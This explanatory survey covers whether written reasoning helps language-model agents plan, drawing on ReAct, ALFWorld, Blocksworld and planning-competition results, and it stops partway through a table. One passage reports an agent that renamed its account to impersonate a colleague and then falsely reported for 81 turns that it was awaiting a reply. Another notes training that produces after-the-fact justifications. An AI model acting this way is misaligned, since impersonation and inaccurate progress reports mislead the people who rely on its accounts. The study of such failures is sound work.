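# Does written reasoning help language-model agents reach their goals, and why is it hard to steer?

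## What it means for a language model to plan in words

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates what text should come next. In current AI research, an agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a web browser or a code repository, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Most agents write before they act. The text may be a numbered plan, a remark on what the last result meant, or pages of trial and error that no user reads. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or written reasoning. Since late 2024, AI companies have also offered reasoning models, which they train to reason at length in writing before responding. This training is mostly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

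An agent with a plan often does better than one without. A language model writes the plan by the same procedure it uses for all its other text, which explains why the plan can help but isn't guaranteed to.

### How a model's text becomes its input

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes all the tokens so far and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A thousand-token answer therefore takes about a thousand passes. The model generates reasoning tokens the same way it generates the final answer, and every token becomes input to all later passes.

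Feeding the text back in matters because a single pass can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer draws only on the one below. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), information travels at most L steps in one pass through L layers. A calculation that needs more sequential steps can't be done in a single pass. But once the model has written down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it and use all the layers again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to go through. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a network's "opaque serial depth"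 as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, and calculates upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models.

The argument applies only to computations too long for one pass. The model may not need the text for shorter ones, and even on a hard problem, some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the text. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the text can also be wrong, or that later passes can fail to use it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) surveys earlier work in which researchers sometimes decoded a model's answer before its reasoning began.

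The distinction between written plans and implicit reasoning matters for every experiment on planning. A written plan is a sequence of intended steps or subgoals in natural language, which the agent may or may not follow later. Implicit reasoning is computation in the model's weights and activations (the numbers the model computes while producing each token) that shapes words or actions without appearing as a plan. An agent that writes no plan can still behave in an orderly way. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd, 2024) describes agents that choose only the next step. Their designers assume that the model maintains an internal plan, which becomes visible one action at a time.

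Modern interest in written reasoning goes back to Wei, Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They claimed that a sufficiently large model, given a prompt with a few worked examples that show the intermediate steps, will write such steps itself and solve more arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of thought and did worse than with ordinary prompts.

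In two of their control experiments, Wei and colleagues tested why written reasoning improved the model's answers. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning, which gave it extra tokens without content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither did much better than ordinary prompting, so for those models the steps had to have content and come before the answer to help much. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, and found that two had done so by coincidence.

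### The agent loop

A model solving a math problem is finished once it answers, but an agent has to act in an environment that responds to its actions. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the loop that most agents still use in some form. At each step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ based on its context *c*ₜ, the record of all observations and actions so far. ReAct adds another kind of output, the thought, which has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. A thought only adds to the context on which the next action depends. The software that runs this loop, executes the actions and manages the record is called the harness.

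Each thought a model writes, good or bad, becomes part of its context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply, which was consistent with the earlier text in its context.

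People who say that planning helps agents may mean that writing a plan makes the agent more likely to complete its task, that the plan would reach the goal if anyone carried it out, or that the plan determines what the agent does next. These claims need separate evidence, because an agent can write a flawed plan, drop it after two steps and still succeed, or write a flawless plan and not follow it.

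Language-model agents often don't carry out the plans they are given, even when the same model wrote them. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write plans, then gave each plan to an ordinary ReAct agent running on the same model. A rule-based program checked whether the agent performed the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Agents did so in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one model followed 37% of its plans with four or five steps and about 1% of those with eight to ten.

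When the harness enforced the plan's structure, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%. Following the plan more closely probably does not explain all of that gain, because the best-performing setup there executes several candidate plans and keeps the most promising run.

In the other study, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), people wrote the plan. The study examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, which tries to fix reported bugs in real software. Its standard instructions lay out four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. Nothing enforces this plan, which Liu and colleagues call "advisory". The agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with no plan, but a poor plan was worse than none. Without a plan in the prompt, they followed workflows learned in training, a form of implicit reasoning, and these were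 often incomplete. Deleting a phase from the instructions lowered the success rate even when the agent usually skipped that phase. A plan can therefore affect the outcome even where the agent does not follow it, so a higher success rate is not enough to show that the plan guided the agent's actions.

### Three blocks and a missing step

A plan's validity is the easiest of these matters to check, at least in a world with exact rules. Planning researchers have long used a toy world called Blocksworld, and *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives its rules in plain words. A hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table only if the block is clear (nothing lies on top of it) and the hand is empty. It can unstack a block from another under similar conditions, and it can put a held block on the table or stack it on another clear block.

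Suppose block B sits on block A, block C stands beside them on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with C on A and A on B. A model might write:

*First unstack B from A, so that A is free. Then pick up A and stack it on B. Finally, pick up C and stack it on A.*

This plan fails at the second action, because picking up A requires an empty hand and the hand still holds B after the first. Most people would miss this when reading the plan, perhaps because a person building the tower would put B down without thinking. The repaired plan has six actions.

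| Action | What must be true first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack B from A | B is on A and clear; hand empty | Hand holds B; A is clear |
| Put down B | Hand holds B | B is on the table; hand empty |
| Pick up A | A is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds A |
| Stack A on B | Hand holds A; B is clear | A is on B; hand empty |
| Pick up C | C is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds C |
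| Stack C on A | Hand holds C; A is clear | C is on A, A is on B |

The conditions in the middle column are called preconditions, and the changes on the right are called effects. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard formal notation for preconditions, effects, initial states and goals. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem mathematically as a set of states *S*, an initial state, a set of goal states *G*, a set of actions *A*, and a function *T* that maps a state and an action to the next state. A plan is a list of actions that leads, through *T*, from the initial state to a state in *G*.

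A valid plan is a sequence of actions in which every action is allowed when the agent takes it and the last state satisfies the goal. The fluent plan above is invalid because it contains an action that the rules forbid. The six-action plan, if stopped after the fourth action, would break no rule but would miss the goal because C would still be on the table. A valid plan may also be longer than necessary. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 used six actions where four would do, and the plan counted as a success.

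Soundness and completeness are properties of a planner, the program or model that produces plans. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A simple search program can have both properties in the three-block world, which has only 22 states, counting those with a block in the hand. The program starts from the initial state, tries only actions whose preconditions hold, and continues until it reaches the goal or runs out of new states. Any plan it returns is therefore valid, and if it returns none, no plan exists.

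Next-token prediction has no required step that checks whether an action is valid. The network computes how probable the words "pick up A" are after the words so far, and it can do so without checking whether the hand is empty. Training can make valid continuations far more likely than invalid ones, and writing out the state after each action gives the model useful information for predicting later words. But nothing prevents the software from selecting an invalid continuation, so the method is not sound.

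It is not complete either. The model stops after a limited number of attempts, so its failure to find a plan does not show that none exists. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) contrasts conventional planners, which come with a guarantee in a narrow set of domains, with language models, which can offer plausible suggestions in many more.

A language model can plan very well without any guarantee that its plans are correct. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that one recent model solved more competition-style problems than the leading conventional planners. The researchers still checked every plan with a separate validation program and discarded those that failed.

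### How errors add up

A small error rate matters more as plans get longer. If a task takes *n* steps and the agent gets each one right independently with probability *p*, the chance that it gets them all right is *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, the agent gets the six-action block plan right about 94% of the time. The chance falls below one half at 69 steps and is about 37% at 100.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula, which is that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. The number of steps an agent can manage with success probability *s* is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it increases the number of steps the agent has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

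Sinha and colleagues say this rests on two simplifying assumptions, that each step has the same, independent chance of error and that the model never corrects itself. Their experiment shows that the first assumption fails. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn told them which word's number to look up and add to a running total, so the plan was complete and correct from the start. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But without written reasoning, even the best model made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, later accuracy fell further, so one error made the next more likely. Reasoning models, which wrote before answering, did not show this effect.

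Agents can also do better than independent errors would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks involving web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed about 95% of the tasks when given them one at a time. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-task chains, but it passed 73%. Part of the difference may come from the grading, which checks only the end of a chain and the earlier results that later ones depend on. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent error "a useful null model". That seems about right, since it provides a baseline for comparing agents but predicts the performance of any particular agent poorly.

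A language model that notices and repairs its errors violates the independence assumption, because what it does at step 41 depends on what went wrong at step 40. A wrong step also no longer ends the run. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple mathematical model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being permanently lost. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs errors, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step.

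Those numbers are invented for illustration, and real agents may repair much less. Wang and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch a mistake in time, but it does show that an agent can have the correction in its context and still carry on with the original plan.

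## Household tasks: agents that think before they act

Much of the early evidence that agents benefit from writing down their thoughts comes from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent reads descriptions of a simulated home and types short commands such as "go to cabinet 1". In the simplest of the six types of task, it puts an object somewhere. In the others, it has to clean, heat or cool the object first, deal with two objects, or examine something under a lamp. A game can have more than 50 locations.

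ALFWorld, like Blocksworld, runs on PDDL rules. When an agent tries an action whose preconditions don't hold, the game returns "Nothing happens." But the agent can't make a complete plan in advance, because it sees what a place contains only after going there. It has to search, and general knowledge about homes shortens the search, since a desk lamp is more likely to be on a desk than in a fridge.

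### One ReAct episode

Yao and colleagues tested their ReAct loop on ALFWorld by showing a language model two solved games, with thoughts written by people, and then giving it a new one. In one of the solved games, the task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet.

The agent begins the episode with two thoughts. In the first, it restates the task, which is to find a spray bottle, take it and put it on the toilet. In the second, it lists likely places, including the cabinets, the countertop and the sink, and decides to check them one by one, starting with cabinet 1. The game returns "OK." after each thought, and nothing in the house changes. The agent then goes to cabinet 1, which holds a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. Cabinet 2 is closed, so the agent opens it and sees a candle and a spray bottle. In another thought, it notes that it has found the spray bottle and needs to take it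 next. It takes the bottle, goes to the toilet and puts it there.

Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write a thought, and most actions follow without one. Their examples use thoughts to divide the goal into subgoals, keep track of finished ones, pick the next, and guess where an object might be. An agent that writes only actions has to do all this without writing any of it down. In one game, such an agent kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

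### What the thoughts added in 2022

Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model that is no longer in service. For each type of task, they wrote three solved games that included thoughts and built six prompts from different pairs of these games. The action-only agent got the same solved games with the thoughts deleted. Both agents then played 134 new games.

The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the tasks, and the best action-only prompt solved 45%. The best of six prompts overstates how well each method usually does, but the average ReAct prompt (57%) and even the worst (48%) also beat the best action-only prompt. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert solutions for each type of task, solved 37%. Written reasoning helped most with heating (96% with it, 74% without) and cooling (86% with it, 67% without). On tasks with two objects, the best prompt of each kind solved 41%.

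The second test was WebShop, a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a request, such as one for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and has to search, choose options and buy. On 500 requests, the ReAct agent bought a product that met every requirement 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for the action-only agent and 59.6% for human experts. In its written thoughts, the ReAct agent often connected a vague request to the options on a product page, for example by judging that a certain size of ottoman would count as space-saving.

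Yao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. They rewrote the thoughts in the ALFWorld examples to only break down the current goal and state the current subgoal, leaving out when a subgoal was complete, which came next, and where to look. The best score fell from 71% to 53%, and the agents often misjudged whether they had finished a subgoal. So for PaLM, the content of the thoughts seems to have accounted for much of their benefit. In a single demonstration, a person got a failing agent to succeed by deleting a false sentence from one thought and adding hints to another.

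### Moving, scrambling and emptying the thoughts

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) of Arizona State University presented the main challenge to this account in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They asked whether it matters that thoughts come between actions, whether the content of the thoughts matters, and how much depends on the similarity between the solved examples and the new task. They edited only the examples in the ReAct setup, but this also changed the agent's own thoughts because the models closely copied the form of the examples.

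To test whether the position of the thoughts matters, the researchers gathered them all into one long thought at the start. They reworded the thoughts conditionally ("once I find a spraybottle") because the agent can't know at that point where anything is. Another version also replaced the names of objects and places with phrases such as "the object" and "the desired location".

The researchers changed the content in four ways. In the placebo version, each thought contained only a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. In the reversed version, the sentences within each thought appeared in reverse order. The failure version showed the agent attempting actions that the game rejected, such as putting down a bottle it had never picked up, and gave no guidance on what to do next. The last version added a thought explaining each failure.

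*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), an expanded version of the study, added an action-only agent for comparison. The table gives the paper's ALFWorld success rates in percent. The two GPT-4 columns are for different releases of the model.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
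| Actions only | 34.3 | 44.0 | – | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts first, names removed | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Failures with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
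| One example from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

A few results differ between the 2024 and 2025 versions. GPT-3.5-Instruct's score with standard ReAct is 44.7% in the 2024 paper and 50.7% in the 2025 one. The 2024 paper reported only one GPT-4 model, which scored 23.3% with standard ReAct, 43.3% with all thoughts first and 36.6% with placebo thoughts. Its appendix identifies that model as GPT-4-0613, but the 2025 table lists the same results under the older GPT-4-0314 and adds new results for GPT-4-0613.

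Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's performance comes neither from mixing thoughts with actions nor from what the thoughts contain. The evidence on mixing is fairly strong. Every GPT model did better with all its thoughts at the start than with them mixed in, and Claude Opus did only slightly worse. But an agent that states its whole approach before acting is still reasoning in writing, so this doesn't show that writing thoughts is useless. Of the four models also tested without thoughts, three did better when all their thoughts came first. The exception is GPT-4-0613, which solved 70% of games without thoughts, 40% with all its thoughts first, and no more than 60% with any other prompt.

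Thoughts can also lead an agent away from a solution it already has. In one game, the agent had found a pencil and needed to put it on a shelf. At shelf 1, it wrote that the shelf was empty and that it therefore had to find another. At shelf 2, it wrote that the shelf held a mug and that it needed an empty one. It never finished the task. The agent solved the same game when it wrote all its thoughts at the start.

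Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that task-specific reasoning is not the source of the agents' performance is weaker, mainly because of the Claude Opus results. To save money, they ran Claude Opus and GPT-4-0314 on only 60 games. With placebo thoughts, Claude Opus fell from 34 solved games (56.6%) to 18 (30%), and its success rate was also 30% when the thoughts explained failures. They mention the placebo decline, but it is twice the size of GPT-4-0314's gain with the same placebo thoughts, from 14 games to 22. With samples this small, GPT-4-0314's gain could easily be chance, but Claude Opus's loss is much harder to explain that way.

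The content of the thoughts may matter only to models that benefit from them, which would reconcile the results. Standard ReAct beat the action-only prompt for Claude Opus and GPT-3.5-Instruct, the same two models that did worse with placebo thoughts. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-0613, the original thoughts had lowered the score, so replacing them with empty phrases did no harm. However, this pattern covers only four models, and for GPT-3.5-Instruct it depends on the revised figure of 50.7%. It also doesn't explain why Claude Opus still scored 53.3% with the failure examples, which offered no guidance either.

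On WebShop, Bhambri and colleagues found that no model or prompt succeeded more than 8% of the time, far below the 40% of 2022. They didn't have the original requests, so they drew new ones at random, which they suspect made the examples less similar to the tasks. Claude Opus's score of 4% means two successful purchases out of 50, and comparing rates this low tells us almost nothing about the effect of written thoughts.

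### What similar examples explain

The largest effects in the study came from changing which task the examples showed. When both examples came from a different type of task, no model solved more than 6.6% of games. With the thoughts placed first, GPT-3.5-Turbo still dropped from 46.6% to 10.4%. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6%, although Claude Opus lost only about seven points. Verma and colleagues take this as a sign that the models retrieve and adapt the examples in the prompt and do little reasoning of their own.

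Some of the collapse may happen simply because the agent doesn't know the game's commands, which it can learn only from the examples. An agent that has to heat an egg but has seen only examples of moving objects has probably never seen the command for heating.

But missing commands can't explain every failure. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it had to put away two objects but the examples showed only one, even though the second object requires the same commands as the first. Its success rate on simple placement tasks also fell, from 18% to 0%, when the examples showed heating an object and then placing it. A model that could generalize from the examples should have managed both tasks.

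The similarity between the examples and the new tasks therefore explains a good deal about when these agents succeeded. It can't explain why thoughts helped PaLM, because the ReAct and action-only agents of 2022 saw the same solved games. Nor does it explain why Claude Opus did worse when only the thoughts in its examples changed. To find out whether similarity affects how much thoughts help, researchers would have to compare agents with and without thoughts on unfamiliar tasks, where there is less to copy. The tests with mismatched examples in this study come close, but nearly all their scores are too low to show a difference.

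### Agents trained to think

Copying from examples matters less now, because the strongest ALFWorld agents of 2026 learn the game through reinforcement learning. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write its reasoning before every action. Training started near the end of solved games, where a few correct actions could earn the reward, and the starting point gradually moved back to the beginning. The agent reached 96.1% on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop. With ReAct prompting and no such training, the same model scores 31.2% and 19.5%.

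Prompting a much larger model doesn't close the gap. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-235B solved 61% of ALFWorld games with ReAct, while three other planning methods using the same model solved 89% to 97%. Two other models have no ReAct score because they kept sending commands the game couldn't parse. GPT-4o scored zero in Bhambri and colleagues' tests for the same reason, although Du and colleagues list it at 48% from earlier work with a different prompt. These comparisons partly measure whether a model keeps to the required format.

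The jump from 31.2% to 96.1% doesn't measure how much thinking contributes, because training changed how the agent acts as well as what it writes. Du and colleagues tested parts of their method by varying the order of training and the way the agent received credit for its actions, but every trained agent in their experiments wrote thoughts.

A high score on ALFWorld isn't strong evidence of reasoning either. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a short program that searches places in order of how often they held the target object in the training games. When it finds the object, it runs a fixed routine for that type of task. The program uses no language model and writes no thoughts, but it solved all 134 standard test games in fewer than ten steps on average.

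Chen and Chen then tested what information trained agents use. These agents receive a list of possible actions at every step, which Yao and colleagues' prompts did not include. If the list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4", the agent can tell that the bowl is there without reading the cabinet's description. One agent that normally solved 91.8% of games still solved 74.6% when the researchers blanked out every description. It also largely ignored whether its actions had worked. When the researchers made some actions fail, it repeated the failed action right away in only 13 of 403 cases, and usually discovered the problem later, when its next step was impossible.

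Yet the same agent followed written advice. When the researchers added a false hint about where the object was, the agent went there first in every game, and its success rate fell by 27 points. Text in the context can therefore direct a trained agent, but this hint came from outside, so the result doesn't show whether the agent's own thoughts direct it in the same way.

Training can weaken that connection. In part of its ALFWorld training, *TrajEvolve* (2026) gives the model an action that has already been chosen and trains it to write only the reasoning that justifies it. This reasoning may read just like a thought that led to the action, so a fluent explanation next to a correct action is poor evidence that the explanation came first.

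Several 2026 experiments removed written guidance from agents and measured the drop in success. In *STRIDE* (2026), an ALFWorld agent receives a written strategy retrieved from a collection of skills. Deleting the strategy after training lowered the agent's success rate from 92.7% to 72.9%, while deleting the more detailed tactical advice lowered it by 3.6 points. Some of the drop from deleting the strategy may come from the unfamiliar input, because the agent had trained with the strategy. The agent also hadn't written the strategy itself. In *WM-R1* (2026), removing the chain of thought from a trained agent that operates a phone lowered its success rate from 39.8% to 34.6%.

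*Reason to Play* (2026) tested eight reasoning models on games they had to learn while playing. The models solved between 11% and 65% of the games with their earlier reasoning in the context, and between 13% and 31% with only their past observations and actions. These ranges imply that the weakest model did slightly better without its earlier reasoning, while the strongest fell from 65% to at most 31%, although the paper calls the result a uniform collapse.

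In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs on WebShop and on a game of science experiments, deleted all thoughts after a certain turn, and checked whether the model would still choose the original actions. Some thoughts were enough for only one more action, while others supported several. The researchers used these results to train an agent that skips thoughts it doesn't need. On WebShop, it wrote 80.2% less reasoning than an agent with standard training and did about as well. The task evidently needed some reasoning, but much less than the standard agent wrote.

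On ALFWorld itself, *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) comes closest to isolating the role of the thoughts. It reports an experiment that altered agents' reasoning at successive stages of reinforcement learning and measured how consistent their actions remained. This tests the link between a thought and the next action more directly than a success rate can, but it doesn't measure how much the thought helps the agent finish the chore. An agent that opens a different cabinet first may still find the spray bottle.

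## Block stacking and planning competitions: from failure to valid long plans

Formal planning problems leave less room for error than household chores because the model writes the whole plan before taking any action, and a single illegal action makes the plan invalid. In 2023, the best language model failed most problems with three to five blocks. By 2026, the best one solved slightly more competition problems than the winners of an international planning contest.

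### GPT-4 in 2023

The Blocksworld rules in the three-block example come from PlanBench, a benchmark that translates PDDL problems into ordinary English. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 actions or fewer. Researchers still use PlanBench; *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), for instance, reports results on four of its problem types.

In the 2023 study *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Karthik Valmeekam and his colleagues gave GPT-4 the rules of a small world and a new problem, sometimes with a solved example. GPT-4 had one attempt at each problem, and a standard program called VAL checked its plans. On average, about 12% were valid.

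That average covers very different results. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems and 14% of 200 problems about moving packages by truck and airplane. It solved only 4.3% on Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but changes the names, so that "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". When the names were random strings, it solved 2%. The new names make no difference to a conventional planner, which uses only preconditions and effects. After seeing one example, 39 of 50 people (78%) wrote a valid plan for an ordinary Blocksworld problem.

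The researchers also regraded GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under two lenient rules. One ignored the preconditions of actions, and the other ignored whatever an action undoes, so a block that was once clear stayed clear. Even with both rules, about 39% of the plans didn't reach the goal, so GPT-4's errors were not only slips such as forgetting that the hand was full.

Written reasoning made little difference on ordinary Blocksworld. The researchers showed GPT-4 an example that gave, for every action, the state before it, why it was allowed and the state after it, and GPT-4 wrote its own plans in the same way. It solved 214 of the 600 problems, compared with 206 without the reasoning. On Mystery Blocksworld, where the names give no clues, the number rose from 26 to 54. A doubling on 600 problems is unlikely to be chance, although the study describes this as no significant improvement. Tracking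 the state in writing probably helped there, but GPT-4 still failed on more than nine in ten of these problems.

The study attributes GPT-4's successes to pattern matching, mainly because a model that reasons about the rules should still succeed when the names change. This is a reasonable reading of the results, and it set a clear test for later models, which would have to solve renamed problems nearly as well as ordinary ones.

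### Teaching GPT-4 an algorithm

One possible explanation for these failures was that nobody had shown the models how to solve the problems. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this by writing prompts that ranged from very general to very narrow:

- The most general prompt added only the words "let's think step by step".
- The proof prompt could work for any PDDL problem. Its examples tracked the state and justified each action, as in the 2023 study.
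- The Blocksworld prompt taught an algorithm for every Blocksworld problem, which is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. The resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.
- The stacking prompt covered only problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack.
- The narrowest prompt covered only stacks in alphabetical order.

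In one published example, GPT-4 received the proof prompt with the same three-block problem, in which a careless planner would try to pick up A while the hand still holds B. All six of GPT-4's actions were valid. After unstacking B, it wrote that the hand was holding B, and it put B down before picking up A.

Stechly and colleagues then compared prompts on 261 problems in which every block started on the table and the goal was a specified stack of 3 to 20 blocks. These problems hardly need planning, since the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given by the goal. The table shows the percentage each model solved. It leaves out the alphabetical prompt, which doesn't apply to most of these stacks.

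| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General Blocksworld examples, no reasoning | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Proof prompt | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Blocksworld prompt | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Stacking examples, no reasoning | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

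With the stacking prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 3.8% to 59.3%. Stacking examples without reasoning raised it only to 8.8%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning in the examples. This comparison is much stronger evidence for the value of written reasoning than the 2023 results, at least on problems this simple.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts give meaningful improvements only when they are extremely specific to the type of problem, and they write that only the narrowest prompt comes near the gain to 59.3%. Their table doesn't support this. GPT-4 reached 51.3% with the more general Blocksworld prompt, achieving most of that gain. GPT-4-Turbo did almost equally well with both prompts, and Claude 3 Opus did considerably better with the Blocksworld prompt.

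The results support a weaker version of their conclusion. The proof prompt, which could apply to any planning problem, barely helped GPT-4 and lowered Claude 3 Opus's score. The models benefited when the prompt included an algorithm someone had already worked out for Blocksworld, but a general method for checking actions was not enough. The stacking problems were also easier than the examples in the Blocksworld prompt, because there were no stacks to take apart first.

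The second part of the study's argument is that the gains fade as stacks grow. The stacking examples were only two or three blocks high, and accuracy fell sharply with height under every prompt. A model that had learned the algorithm should be able to build taller stacks, since adding the fifteenth block works like adding the third. Still, GPT-4's decline can't have been immediate. If the 261 problems were spread evenly over all heights, it must have solved some stacks of 13 blocks or more to reach a success rate of 59.3%.

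Accumulating errors could produce the same decline even in a model that had learned the algorithm. Stechly and colleagues tried to rule this out with arithmetic. They gave several models all 118 one-step problems that use single-digit numbers and have a single-digit answer, and every model solved them all. But GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell as it worked through longer expressions made of such steps, and they concluded that it hadn't learned the algorithm. However, simplifying a long expression also requires finding the innermost brackets and copying the rest correctly, which the one-step problems don't test.

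On other tasks, the effect of problem length varied. GPT-4-Turbo had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had each flipped it or left it alone. With written reasoning, it was always right with up to four people, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until there were 31. When it had to join the last letters of a list of words, its accuracy soon collapsed, although its answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number.

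### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Accuracy fell to nearly zero above a certain puzzle size, on two of the puzzles even when the prompt contained the solution algorithm. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tallest towers required more text than the models could output and that some river-crossing puzzles had no solution, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the 15-disk tower, and they usually wrote a correct one. Shojaee and colleagues later removed towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs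 of people. But the models had also failed on much smaller puzzles. With eight disks, they typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, and most failed a river crossing that takes only 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the output limit and suggests that the models chose to cut their answers short. That can't explain an illegal move around move 40, so the two objections account only for the failures on the largest puzzles.

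### 360 competition problems

Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, or types of problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked its plan.

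Three conventional planners attempted the same tasks, with up to 30 minutes per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. The table shows how many tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and the strongest planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved in each domain. The last column gives the highest score among the three planners.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu | Best planner in the domain |
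|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 34 | 21 | 29 | 29 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) | 44 | 38 | 23 | 31 |
| Floortile (painting patterns on a floor) | 25 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
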